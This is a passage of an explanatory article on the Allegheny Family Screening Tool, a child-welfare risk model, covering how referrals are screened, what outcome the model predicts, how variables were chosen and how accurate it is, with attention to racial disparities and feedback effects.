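# The Allegheny Family Screening Tool: which human decisions determined which families were investigated

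## How a report of neglect becomes an investigation

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) is a statistical model that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, consult when they decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The county's Department of Human Services (DHS) began using it in August 2016. When a report arrives, the software uses linked county records on the people in it to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. In current versions, a higher score means a higher estimated chance that a court will remove a child from home within two years. A worker considers the score and what the caller said, then recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor approves or changes the recommendation.

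People chose what the score would predict and which records it would use. A family gets a score only if somebody reports them.

### From the hotline to the family's door

Pennsylvania law requires some professionals, such as teachers, to report suspected maltreatment, and neighbours and relatives may report it too. Callers can use the county's own hotline or ChildLine, the statewide hotline, whose staff email the report to the county. Each report becomes a referral, which can cover several children and also lists parents, the alleged perpetrator and other adults in the household.

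State staff then put the referral into one of two legal categories. A Child Protective Services (CPS) referral alleges abuse as state law defines it. A General Protective Services (GPS) referral mostly alleges neglect, meaning that inadequate care may be putting a child at risk. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, counted what callers alleged in 93,650 referrals from January 2010 to September 2019. Of the CPS referrals, 64% alleged physical maltreatment and 18% sexual abuse. The most common GPS allegations were inadequate physical care (29%) and a caregiver's substance abuse (22%). Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract to the county, still work with it and have interests in a data consulting company. These ties matter a good deal for the study's evaluation of the tool,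 but much less for simple counts like these.

The county must investigate every CPS referral, starting within 24 hours. The software scores these referrals too, but the score plays no part in the decision. The county may investigate a GPS referral or close it, so the tool directly affects families only through GPS referrals.

Most referrals are GPS referrals, though the exact share depends on the count. They made up 85% of the sample that Rittenhouse and colleagues used, but that figure is inflated because the state's old practice of expunging records had removed the CPS referrals from before 2015. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) lists 11,751 GPS referrals among the 15,768 that the county received in 2017, or about 75%.

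The call screener who takes a referral now gathers information from the caller and the county's records, runs the tool and makes a recommendation. A supervisor makes the final decision. Screening a referral in sends it to investigation, and screening it out closes it without one. Before deciding, staff can also order a field screen, which is a check on the child's safety and well-being. For the highest scores, a rule called the high-risk protocol makes investigation the default, but a supervisor can override it. Staff screened in 44.4% of GPS referrals over the whole period that Rittenhouse and colleagues studied, which includes time before and after the tool's launch.

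A different worker, usually in one of the regional offices, then investigates. The investigator visits the home, talks to people who know the child, such as teachers and relatives, and may collect medical information. State law allows 60 days for the investigation. During or after it, the investigator and a supervisor decide whether to open a case, which can mean monitoring, or services that the family accepts voluntarily or is required to accept. If there are unresolved fears that a child is in imminent danger, a court can order placement, which means removing the child into foster care.

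A GPS investigation cannot lead to an entry in the state's ChildLine registry, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), but the decision to screen in a GPS referral can still have serious consequences for a family. In the 2010–2019 sample, a court removed at least one child within three months in 9.2% of the GPS referrals that staff had screened in, against 5.3% of CPS referrals. Part of the reason is surely that screeners had already screened out the GPS referrals that worried them least, while every CPS referral was screened in.

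Investigators, caseworkers and courts never see the score. Rittenhouse and colleagues add that screeners work in a central office and investigators in regional ones, so the two groups have little chance to talk. The tool can still affect which children a court removes, because it can change which families are investigated. In 2019, leaders of the Allegheny County Department of Human Services planned to explore giving the score to the managers who assign and supervise investigations, but as of April 2024 the department still described it as visible only at the screening stage.

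### Who reports, and about whom

A reporter decides which family to report before any of these officials acts. In the GPS referrals of the 2010–2019 sample, 22% of reports came from agencies, 17% from family members, 13% from schools, 12.5% from anonymous callers, 12% from sources that the study groups under "law", and 9% from medical staff. Dividing the study's counts gives a screen-in rate of about 69% for reports from the law group and about 31% for anonymous ones. This gap doesn't prove that screeners trust police more than anonymous callers, since the two groups probably report different things.

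At least one Black child appeared in 49.8% of GPS referrals and 51.0% of CPS referrals, in a county whose population is 13.5% Black. The referral figures count any referral that includes a Black child, while the population figure covers residents of all ages, but no plausible adjustment for that difference would close a gap this large. Since the CPS share is about the same as the GPS share, the disparity existed before the county's screeners exercised any discretion.

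Researchers disagree about why the racial gap in referrals exists. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research in which physicians were more likely to report possible abuse when the child was Black and more likely to miss it when the child was White. They also cite work that attributes most of the gap to real differences in the risk of maltreatment, which follow differences in poverty. In several studies, the disparities shrink or even reverse once researchers control for income. Both explanations could be true, and the Allegheny counts can't separate them. The counts do show that the gap exists before the tool is used. DHS called incoming referrals the most racially disproportionate step in the process, and a screening tool can't change that step because it only sorts families whom reporters have already named.

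### Screening before August 2016

Allegheny County's screeners could look up an unusually large amount of information. DHS had linked child welfare records with data on mental health treatment, drug and alcohol services, homelessness services and more, and screeners could also search court and jail databases. But they had no rule for using all this information.

Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), an evaluation that the county commissioned, draws on interviews with 23 DHS staff in July 2016, just before the tool's launch. Some screeners said they searched the linked records for nearly every report, and others said they did so for fewer than half. A search usually took 10 to 15 minutes, but it could take an hour or several hours for families with a long history. Screeners then mostly collected information and supervisors decided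 whether to investigate, though screeners often gave their view.

The county could not check whether a screener had looked at the records at all. *Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2017), the developers' own account of the first model, reports that, as a result, staff might count a father's recent criminal record towards investigation for one child and ignore the same fact for another. Screeners told Rittenhouse and colleagues that they went mainly by the child's age and the allegation. Screeners normally learned how a referral turned out only if a child died or nearly died, so one with poor judgment could go on for years without finding out.

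DHS says that under this system staff screened out one in four of the highest-risk referrals and screened in almost half of the lowest-risk ones. The department has repeatedly used this contrast as a main argument for the tool, and it needs careful interpretation.

"Risk" here means the score the model would have given, which the developers calculated afterwards from old records. In their historical data, 22% of the highest-scoring group ended up in placement within two years, against 1.8% of the lowest-scoring group. But most of the highest-scoring group were not placed, and the first model ignored the current allegation, so a screener who closed a high-scoring referral because the complaint was trivial may have been right.

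DHS reports that staff screened in 48% of the lowest-risk referrals under the old system, twice the 24% in a table that Vaithianathan and colleagues published two years earlier. The figures for the highest-risk referrals match, with staff screening out about one in four. The low-risk figures presumably rest on different definitions of "lowest risk," but DHS does not explain the difference, so it is unclear how much effort the old system wasted on low-risk referrals.

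### Why the county commissioned a tool

The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported that the county lacked the resources to investigate everything. The county also held a large amount of data that its staff used unevenly. In 2014 DHS issued a request for proposals whose aims did not mention the hotline. It asked for ways to make service decisions more consistent and better grounded in county records, to direct public resources fairly to the most vulnerable clients, and to improve residents' health and safety.

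Fifteen teams applied. An evaluation committee chose a group led by Rhema Vaithianathan, an economist at Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand, where researchers had already studied using administrative data to predict which children were at risk. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, then at the University of Southern California, was also a member. The contract dates from the autumn of 2014. The project did not decide until mid-2015 to use the model when a report reaches the hotline, which the developers call the "most promising, ethical, and readily implemented" place for one. They do not say who made that choice, which determined which families the tool could affect. There were other options, since DHS later became interested in using the score during investigations.

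The Allegheny Family Screening Tool and its evaluations cost $1,185,424. Auckland University of Technology received $500,000 for the model and Deloitte $280,000 for the software. Stanford University received $310,000 and Hornby Zeller $95,424 for two outside evaluations. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) lists the Richard King Mellon Foundation, Casey Family Programs and a pool of local foundations as funders. Casey and the local pool paid for the evaluations as well as part of the tool's development.

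When the county launched the tool in August 2016, it also changed other parts of screening. Screeners, who had mostly gathered facts, now had to rate each referral for risk and safety and make a formal recommendation. DHS relaxed its rule on field screens, which staff had been required to do before closing a GPS referral involving a child aged six or younger. The new rule lowered that age to three but added some other triggers, such as a fourth referral in two years for a family that nobody had investigated. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, the timing of the launch was unrelated to any other change in how the county screened. But the 2017 account, which shares two of their three authors, records the change to the field-screen rule in a footnote. Any comparison of screening before and after the launch measures the combined effect of the tool and these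 changes.

### Measuring the influence of a stage

With so many decisions in a row, "the algorithm decided" and "a human decided" are both too vague to test. A more useful question is how many referrals would have ended differently if one stage had gone another way. The influence of a stage is the share of referrals whose screening decision would differ if that stage's choice had been different and the other stages had stayed the same. For $N$ referrals, write $d_i$ for the actual decision on referral $i$ and $d_i^{(s)}$ for the decision it would have received under a different choice at stage $s$. Then

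$$I_s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[d_i \neq d_i^{(s)}\right]$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they match. It makes sense to count only GPS referrals, because a CPS referral gets an investigation whatever anyone at the county chooses.

In an invented set of five general protective services (GPS) referrals, referral B scores high mostly because of a father's old jail booking. Choosing to leave jail records out of the model would move B down the ranking, below referral C.

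| Referral | Model with jail records | Model without jail records | Changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | investigate | investigate | no |
| B | investigate | close | yes |
| C | close | investigate | yes |
| D | close | close | no |
| E | close | close | no |

The choice about jail records changed the decisions for families B and C, two of the five, so its influence is 40%. The investigation rate is 40% in both columns, so anyone who looked only at the rate would wrongly conclude that jail records made no difference.

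If a change brings $g$ of $N$ referrals into investigation and takes $l$ out, the investigation rate moves by $(g-l)/N$, while the influence is $(g+l)/N$. The size of the shift in the rate is therefore a lower bound on the influence and can be much smaller than it.

Influence also depends on decisions at the other stages. If the supervisor would have closed referral C whatever its score, dropping jail records changes only B, and the influence falls to 20%. A default that supervisors always override has no influence.

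In the developers' historical table, the top group held 24% of referrals, and staff had screened out a quarter of them. The low-risk group held 20%, and staff had screened in 24% of those. If staff had instead screened in the whole top group, screened out the whole low-risk group, and left their other decisions unchanged, roughly 6% of referrals would have gained an investigation and 5% would have lost one. The overall rate would have risen by about one percentage point, but 11% of decisions would have changed, which is close to 1,300 a year at the 2017 volume of GPS referrals. If staff screened in 48% of a low-risk group that size, as DHS's figure suggests, about 16% of decisions would have changed and the rate would have fallen by nearly four points. DHS reported a similar pattern in the tool's first year, when the rate barely changed but the pool of children under investigation did.

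Nobody can observe $d_i^{(s)}$ directly. For a choice about the model, researchers can partly estimate it by rerunning the model on old referrals with different records or a different cut-off. Estimating it for supervisors' decisions is harder, because nobody can show the same supervisor the same referral twice with different scores and expect the first decision not to affect the second.

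## Choosing the outcome to predict

Before choosing records or cut-offs, the developers had to decide what event the score would predict. They had no usable record of maltreatment, the natural choice, so they used two substitutes, one of which they dropped in 2018. They explain how they chose the two in the 2017 methodology report from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services.

### Why the model does not predict maltreatment

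A screener needs to know how likely a child is to come to harm if the county does nothing, which the developers call "latent" risk. To measure it, they would have needed to know what happened over two years to referred children who received no investigation, services or placement. Researchers who predict hospital readmission can come close to this by studying patients who received no care after discharge, but no child protection agency has a comparable group. Allegheny County had investigated about half of the children in its old referrals, and what happened to them afterwards depended partly on the investigation.

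No county has a complete list of maltreated children, because a lot of abuse goes unreported. So the developers needed a proxy, an event that the county records and that tends to occur alongside maltreatment.

Deaths and near-deaths from maltreatment, which the county calls Act 33 events after a state law, are the hardest outcomes to dispute. The developers found only 21 children who had such an event more than 50 days after a referral between April 2010 and February 2015. The 50-day gap was meant to exclude incidents that the referral itself was about. Staff had screened out 10 of these children, but 21 cases are far too few to fit a model to.

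Another candidate was substantiation, an investigator's finding that the allegation is true. The developers ruled it out because GPS referrals have no "very meaningful definition" of it. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), which uses the county's data from before the tool, lists among the recorded outcomes whether the social worker who visited the home judged the claims substantiated. So the developers seem to have rejected this field because of its quality, not because it was missing. Two of the developers, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, did use substantiation in a New Zealand study with Rouland, *Injury and Mortality Among Children Identified as at High Risk of Maltreatment*. They fitted a model to substantiated findings for children born there in 2010 and used it to score children born there in 2011.

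The developers and the county also had to decide whether the model should predict immediate danger to a child or the likelihood that the family would be in serious trouble a year later. They chose the longer view, borrowing their reasoning from medicine, where a readmission score prompts a doctor to look past the current illness. Screeners already concentrated on the allegation, so the model would add the family's history. As a result, a family could get a high score even when the complaint against it was trivial.

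### Two models in the first version

V1, which the county used from August 2016 to November 2018, contained two models. The re-referral model estimated the chance of a new referral within two years for a child whose referral staff had screened out. The placement model estimated the chance of removal into foster care within two years for a child whose referral staff had screened in. If $x$ is what the county's records showed at the time of the referral and $D$ is the screening decision, the two quantities are

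$$p_{\text{re}}(x)=P(\text{re-referral within 2 years}\mid x,\ D=\text{out})$$

$$p_{\text{pl}}(x)=P(\text{placement within 2 years}\mid x,\ D=\text{in})$$

The developers used referrals from April 2010 to April 2014 so they could follow every child for two full years. They counted each child in a referral as a separate record, whether or not staff had labelled that child a victim, because frontline workers said the label was somewhat arbitrary.

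| | Re-referral model | Placement model |
|---|---|---|
| Children in the data | those whose referrals staff screened out | those whose referrals staff screened in |
| Event | a new referral | removal into foster care |
| Share with the event in two years | 53% | 13% |
| Records when the developers refitted the models in January 2017 | 36,585 | 46,503 |

The shares come from GPS referrals only, while the models also used CPS referrals.

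The developers chose to predict re-referral because they reasoned that nobody needs to call again after a good decision to close a referral. They thought that the county should investigate as few families as it safely could, because an investigation can itself do damage. A model that identified the children unlikely to be referred again would let staff leave those families alone. The developers used placement for the decision to screen in. Workers who remove a child from the home are seriously worried about that child, so the developers took a high chance of placement as a sign of a family with a lot of risk and need.

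Re-referral and placement are both actions adults take in response to a child's situation. A re-referral happens when somebody calls in another report, and a placement happens when the agency seeks one and a judge agrees. In a footnote, the developers warn that a child may have no further contact with the county and still not be safe.

### How the two scores could disagree

The software gave each child a score from 1 to 20 on both the placement and re-referral models, but the screener saw only the highest score in the referral. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), the methodology report for V2, gives an example with two children. The older child scores 12 for placement and 15 for re-referral, and the younger scores 7 and 11. The screener sees a 15, but would have seen a 12 if the tool had used only the placement model.

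The example comes without a count of how often this happened in real referrals, but some figures in the department's 2017 report show that the two outcomes picked out different families. Among the referrals with the highest placement scores, which V1 sent to investigation by default, 22% of children went into placement within two years, against 9% in the next group down. Re-referral was less common in the top group, at 47% against 55%. Part of that reversal was to be expected, because the re-referral score helped to define the lower group and staff had already investigated three-quarters of the top one. But the models also shared few variables. The developers kept 71 in the placement model and 59 in the re-referral model, and about 18 appear in both.

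V1 sent 24% of referrals to investigation by default, using the placement score alone, which limits how much the re-referral model can have mattered. That model could not add a referral to the 24%, but it could raise the score that a screener saw for any of the other 76%. The number of decisions this changed is unknown, but it was probably a small fraction of the 76%, because the score was only advice for those referrals.

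### Why the developers dropped re-referral

V2, which the county introduced in December 2018, predicts placement only. Vaithianathan and colleagues explain in their 2019 report that high re-referral scores could come from custody disputes or other situations in which people call repeatedly about the same thing. Screening staff found that calls with high re-referral scores often didn't seem to need investigation. When the developers compared scores with children's hospital visits for injuries, the re-referral score added nothing to the placement score. They also thought that a model of future referrals overrepresented Black children because of the racial gap in reporting.

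The custody-dispute problem was foreseeable, since the number of calls depends on who is inclined to phone. The racial argument is also sound, but it applies to placement too, if less directly. A court can remove a child only if somebody has reported that child, so families reported more often have more chances of a removal. Fitting the placement model to children who already had a referral reduces this effect but can't eliminate it, because earlier referrals are among the model's predictors.

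The developers changed what "risk" meant when they stopped predicting re-referral. Before December 2018, a score of 15 could mean that a child was likely to be the subject of another call, but afterwards it meant only that the child ranked fairly high for removal by a court. The new meaning is closer to serious harm and easier to defend. But the scale still ran from 1 to 20, and a family like the one in the example could drop three points although nothing in its life had changed. V2 also brought new predictors and a new statistical method, so simply comparing old and new scores would not isolate the effect of the new outcome.

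### What placement measures

Placement is a flawed stand-in for maltreatment because the agency helps decide which children are placed. If caseworkers remove children from poor families more readily than from richer families in the same circumstances, a model that predicts placement well will give the poor families higher scores and still appear highly accurate. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research arguing that the Allegheny tool's scores reflect arbitrary decisions and over-surveillance by the child welfare system. In both methodology reports, the developers acknowledge that this concern is legitimate and that a model like theirs may be predicting how the system responds to a child rather than the child's underlying risk.

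Screeners' past decisions also determined which families had an outcome to learn from, which statisticians call selective labels. For V2, the developers had 82,211 child records, but they fitted and tested the placement model only on the 45,801 in which staff had screened the child in, leaving out the other 44%.

An invented example shows how this can distort a score. There are two groups, each with 100 referrals, and within each group the county's records look the same for every family. In group X, staff investigate the 50 referrals that sound worst on the phone and close the rest. In group Y, they investigate all 100.

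| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 100 | 100 |
| Investigations | 50 | 100 |
| Removals after those investigations | 10 | 15 |
| Placement rate in the model's data | 20% | 15% |
| Removals if staff had investigated everyone | 12 | 15 |
| Placement rate if staff had investigated everyone | 12% | 15% |

The model ranks group X above group Y, but the true order is the reverse. This happens because screeners heard something useful in the calls that the records don't contain. If they had picked 50 families at random instead, the rate among those 50 would have been about 12% and the ranking would have been right.

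The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reported in 2017 that 5% of children whose referrals staff had screened out were in placement within two years, presumably after a later report. The 2021 study and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), an earlier paper on the same hotline, are therefore slightly too strong in treating placement as visible only when staff screened the call in. The 5% can't simply substitute for the missing outcomes, though, because it includes only families who were reported again and then investigated. It is probably lower than the rate that prompt investigations would have produced. Both papers explore a partial remedy, which is to look for kinds of calls that experienced screeners almost always treat alike and use their agreement as evidence about the unseen outcomes.

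A less familiar objection concerns the condition in the formula for $p_{\text{pl}}$. The developers define a screener's question as the chance of harm if nobody acts, but the placement model estimates the chance of removal if the county investigates. If an investigation brings a family help that works, the child stays at home and is recorded as a case with no placement, so the model gives similar families lower scores, even though investigations may help these families most. If an investigation leads to a removal that the child didn't need, the model gives similar families higher scores. The size of either effect is unknown, because measuring it would require a comparison group of children who were left alone, and no agency has one.

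### The comparison with hospital records

The developers' main reply is that hospitals record injuries whether or not the child protection system has acted. If the score reflected only the agency's habits, high-scoring children probably wouldn't go to hospital more often. In the developers' first check, for the 2017 report, 3.14% of children who had ever scored 20 for placement had a hospital visit for a physical assault, against 0.18% of those whose highest score was 1. The rates for accidental falls, which have less to do with maltreatment, were much closer, at 5.25% and 3.79%.

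The fuller version, *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model*, appeared in *JAMA Pediatrics* in August 2020. Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues linked the county's records on 47,305 referred children to records from Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. They compared emergency visits and admissions from 2002 to 2015 between the 5% of children with the highest scores and the 50% with the lowest.

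| Children with a hospital encounter, per 100 | Highest-scoring 5% | Lowest-scoring 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Injury from abuse | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.0 | 0.1 |

A placebo test using cancer, which maltreatment doesn't cause, found no association with the score. Some copies of the abstract give the rates in the table per 1,000 children, but they must be per 100, since assaults alone accounted for 3.14% of top-scoring children in the 2017 check.

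The study's first two authors led the development of the tool, and *Putnam Hornstein CV 2023* lists a $125,000 contract with the county that began in July 2020, a month before the study was published. But the finding is hard to dismiss as an artefact of agency behaviour, and *Using Hospital Data to Predict Child Maltreatment Risk*, by Putnam-Hornstein, Prindle and colleagues, later reported a similar result with another model. It found that risk level was strongly associated with maltreatment-related injuries but not with other medical visits.

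The Pittsburgh result is weaker evidence if the injuries came before the score, and some may have, because the hospital data start eight years before the first referral. A doctor who sees a suspicious injury has to report it, the report can lead to a removal, and the child's later score reflects that history. In their 2019 report, Vaithianathan and colleagues therefore also ran an analysis that counted only injuries after a referral. The association remained but looks much weaker. Children whose referrals met the high-risk protocol, about a quarter of the total, had 1.73 times the odds of a later injury visit and 1.46 times the odds of a visit for an abusive injury, compared with everyone else. Some of the drop from a tenfold gap is due to the broader comparison, which is between the top quarter and everyone else instead of the top 5% and the bottom half.

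The 2019 figures by race are more awkward.

| Odds ratio, high-risk referrals against others | Black children | Non-Black children |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury from abuse | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer (placebo) | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The placebo test fails among non-Black children. The odds ratio for cancer is as large as the one for abusive injury, and its 95% confidence interval (1.16 to 2.43) excludes 1. Childhood cancer is rare, so this could be chance, or high-scoring families may use that hospital more. Either way, the result weakens the claim that the score picks up only abuse-related injuries.

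A high score is also a weaker predictor of later injuries for Black children than for White children. Vaithianathan and colleagues interpret this pattern in the 2020 study as a sign that the tool is particularly sensitive to the risk facing White children, whom the system may be failing to protect. The figures are equally consistent with Black children more often getting high scores for reasons that have little to do with injury. Distinguishing between these explanations would require injury rates for Black and White children with the same score, which odds ratios within each race don't provide.

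Hospital records are also a poor match for the tool because most GPS referrals allege neglect, and a child who is hungry or unsupervised may never see a doctor about it. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a child protection tool elsewhere, offers a stronger design for at least part of the problem. It randomised when screeners had the tool, so the researchers could compare harm after the referral among children screened out with it and without it.

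### What the county calls "harm"

On its current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services says the score estimates "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years". In April 2024, the department described the target more exactly, as safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal within two years. Even that wording assumes that every removal reflects a serious safety problem, but the data record only the removal.

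In the 2017 report, 36% of the children in the top 7% of placement scores went into placement within two years. In the 2020 study, 2% of the top 5% had a hospital encounter for an abuse injury. The models and time spans differ, and hospital records miss most neglect, so the true rate of harm is surely above 2%. But the 36% is a rate of removals, and nobody has measured the rate of harm. The current score estimates the chance that a court will remove a child within two years if the county investigates. A screener who takes it for the chance of harm if the county does nothing may give a high score more weight than the data support.

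## Choosing the records and fitting the model

The Allegheny developers took almost all of the model's data from the county's own Data Warehouse, and that decision determined which parts of a family's past could raise its score. It also meant that the model had long records for some families and almost none for others.

### What the Data Warehouse holds

DHS has run the warehouse since 1998 to store confidential data on people who receive services through the department, according to the county's web page on the tool. For V1, the developers used child welfare records and data on county jail bookings, juvenile probation, behavioural health services and diagnoses, public benefits, and the census poverty rate of each ZIP code, according to the department's 2017 report. The benefits included cash assistance, food stamps and Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal payment to people with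 disabilities.

The developers left out the county's birth records because these weren't yet reaching the warehouse regularly, and its school records because only some districts shared them. They did not expect either to make the model much more accurate.

Other gaps in the data did not result from anyone's decision. The jail data cover only Allegheny County's jail, so a parent who was jailed in another county before moving may have no jail record in the data. Hospital records are kept outside the warehouse, so the developers needed a third party to link them when they tested the model. The warehouse covers people who get services through DHS, so it presumably has no record of therapy or drug treatment that a parent pays for privately.

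In V2, a variable is set to zero when its data are missing. The developers added separate markers for missing data in many categories, but a marker can only flag a gap that the county knows about, so a parent with a privately treated addiction would look the same in the data as a parent with no addiction.

### From more than 800 variables to 112

The developers used 76,964 records from April 2010 to April 2014, one for each child in each referral. For everyone named in the referral, they counted past events over 90, 180, 365 and 548 days. They recorded both whether something had ever happened and how much, such as whether a person had ever been in jail and for how many days. This gave them more than 800 candidate variables.

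The tool's developers cut the list of candidate variables in two rounds. They first fitted a regression to all 76,964 records and dropped every variable with a t-ratio (its estimated weight divided by the uncertainty in that estimate) below 1.6. Then they drew a random 30% of the records, refitted the model, repeated this 50 times and kept the variables with ratios above 2.2. This left 112 variables across the placement and re-referral models.

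The developers call both cut-offs "rather arbitrary" in footnotes and explain that they settled on them by trying others. A cut-off of 1.6 is lenient because about one in nine useless variables would pass it by chance, though the second round should have removed most of those. Different cut-offs would have produced a different list of variables, but the scores would probably have changed much less, because so many of the variables overlap.

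The table shows the number of predictors in the developers' published lists. The V1 column covers the placement model, for which they list 68 of the 71 variables. V2 dropped benefit records and added birth records.

| Kind of record | V1 | V2 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past child welfare contact | 6 | 31 | referrals about this child in the past year |
| Public benefits | 16 | 0 | share of the past two years on food stamps |
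| Juvenile probation | 5 | 12 | whether the alleged perpetrator was ever on it |
| County jail | 0 | 13 | months a parent spent there in the past three years |
| Behavioural health | 2 | 3 | services for substance use |
| Birth records | 0 | 20 | whether Medicaid paid for the delivery |
| Neighbourhood poverty | 2 | 4 | poverty rate above 30% |
| Current allegation | 0 | 14 | truancy |
| Who made the report | 3 | 0 | a relative |
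| Ages, household and other details | 34 | 29 | number of parents aged 20 to 24 |

The number of predictors of one kind is a poor guide to how much they matter. Neither methodology report includes the weights, but DHS supplies them on request.

Surprisingly, no jail variable appears on V1's published lists, even though the developers had complained that staff held a father's criminal record against one family and ignored it in another. Going by those lists, V1 made the treatment consistent by ignoring jail records for everyone. V2 has three predictors that record only whether a person already had a county client number before the call.

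### Whether to use race

After discussions with staff and community members, the county decided that race could go into the model if it made the predictions substantially more accurate. Including it made little difference, as the developers' accuracy measure for placement was 77% with race and 76% without.

Including race in the model changed which children received the highest scores. With race included, Black children made up 56% of the group that V1 would send to investigation by default and 15% of the lowest-risk group. Without it, the shares were 51% and 19%. The developers recommended leaving race out, and the county launched the tool without it.

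These figures give a rough lower bound on the effect of the decision about race. The default group held 24% of referrals. If it was the same size in both versions, using race would have moved at least 1.2% of all referrals into it and the same number out. The default would have changed for about 2.4% of referrals, or some 280 a year at the 2017 volume of GPS referrals. Fewer decisions would have changed, because staff already investigated most of the top group.

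Leaving race out of a model does not remove its influence, as the developers acknowledge, because criminal justice history and other predictors correlate with race. The re-referral model's published list of predictors also includes one drawn directly from race records, a count of people on the referral whose race the county had recorded as "Unknown".

### How the model turns records into a probability

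Logistic regression gives every predictor a weight, adds up the weights that apply to a child, and converts the total into a probability:

$$\eta=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2+\dots+\beta_kx_k,\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_k$ are the child's recorded facts, the $\beta$s are the weights, and $p$ is the estimated chance of placement. The 2017 report describes the V1 model as a probit in one place and as logistic in another. A probit uses a slightly different curve for the last step, but in practice the two give very similar estimates.

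Suppose that one earlier referral in the past year has a weight of 0.5. The weight and the families below are invented.

| Family | Total without the referral | Chance of placement | Total with it | Chance of placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4.0 | 1.8% | −3.5 | 2.9% |
| B | −2.2 | 10.0% | −1.7 | 15.4% |
| C | −0.2 | 45.0% | 0.3 | 57.4% |

The same phone call adds about one percentage point for family A and twelve for family C. It multiplies both families' odds by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, but family C's odds were much higher to begin with. So a new record tends to add the most for a family that already has a long file.

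For V2 the developers started with 451 variables and fitted the weights by LASSO, a version of logistic regression that charges the model for every weight it uses. It chooses the weights that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[y_i\eta_i-\ln\left(1+e^{\eta_i}\right)\right]+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{k}|\beta_j|$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if child $i$ went into placement within two years and 0 if not. The first part is large when the model fits the data badly. The second part grows with the size of the weights, so a variable that improves the fit by less than it costs gets a weight of exactly zero. If $\lambda$ is zero, this is ordinary logistic regression, and as $\lambda$ rises more variables drop out.

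To set $\lambda$, the developers split their fitting data into ten parts, repeatedly fitted the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, and chose the value that gave the best predictions. LASSO kept 126 variables. When two variables carry nearly the same information, LASSO may keep either one and drop the other, so a dropped variable isn't necessarily irrelevant.

Vaithianathan and colleagues also tried random forests and XGBoost, which combine hundreds of decision trees. They chose LASSO because it was about as accurate and its simple list of weights was easier to install and debug.

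### What an accuracy of 76% means

The developers measure accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen child whom a court later removed above a randomly chosen child whom it didn't. Random guessing would score 50% and a perfect model 100%. V1 without race scored 76% for placement and 72% for re-referral. V2 scored 76% for placement.

So the model ranks about three pairs in four correctly. Among children who scored 20 in the V2 test data, about 55% went into placement within two years, so the 76% is not the share of high scores that are correct. V2's ranking was slightly less accurate for Black children (74.4%) than for others (77.4%).

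V1's performance figure was too high. The developers fitted the model on 70% of the records and tested it on the other 30%, but later found that siblings could fall on both sides of the split. Siblings share parents and often go into care together, so training on one makes the other's outcome easier to predict. The developers also used all the records, including the test records, to choose the variables. They don't mention that this let the test data influence the model, though the effect was probably small.

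The sibling problem may also explain why a random forest did so much better than the developers' regression in 2017, scoring 88% for placement against 77%. The developers recommended adding the forest to the tool. When they kept siblings together for V2, the random forest scored 76.3% and LASSO 76.0%. Other things changed between the two tests, but most of the eleven-point advantage probably came from the forest matching children to their siblings.

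The 2017 report compares the model with a rule that flags any referral where somebody involved had at least two other referrals in the past year. The rule flagged 21% of referrals, and 15% of those led to placement within two years. When the developers flagged the same number by model score, 27% led to placement. The model was clearly better than counting calls, although the comparison used V1 data and may share some of the same flaws.

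### How one referral raises the next score

The counts of earlier referrals include every referral, even those that staff closed without an investigation, so a closed call becomes part of the child's record. The developers counted confirmed findings and opened cases separately.

In V2, one closed call about medical neglect from the past 90 days could change at least six predictors for the child. It would count as a referral in the past 90, 365 and 548 days, as a first earlier referral, as an allegation in the past year, and as an earlier report of medical neglect. Nobody can calculate the combined effect without the weights, some of which might be negative. If the weights added up to 0.5, the effect would be the one in the invented table above.

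A family's score could then rise without anything at home getting worse. If somebody calls and a screener closes the referral, a second call about the same thing gets a higher score because of the first. If that score crosses the threshold, investigation becomes the default, and if the investigator opens a case, the next score rises too. Second calls are common in V1's re-referral data.

Past referrals do predict removal. The placement rate was 15% among cases flagged by the simple rule about two earlier calls, against an average of 9%, and a human screener would also take notice of a third call in a year. But the county can't tell how much of this reflects trouble at home and how much reflects a persistent caller. The developers dropped the re-referral model partly because custody disputes could produce high scores. They kept referral counts as predictors of placement, so an angry ex-partner's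 calls can still raise a score. The racial gap in reporting also affects scores through these counts, whether or not race is a variable.

A worse kind of feedback would arise if the developers fitted a new model to removals that the tool had helped cause. Neither V1 nor V2 had this problem. V2's data cover referrals up to July 2014 and outcomes up to 31 July 2016, just before the tool launched.

### Records of poverty

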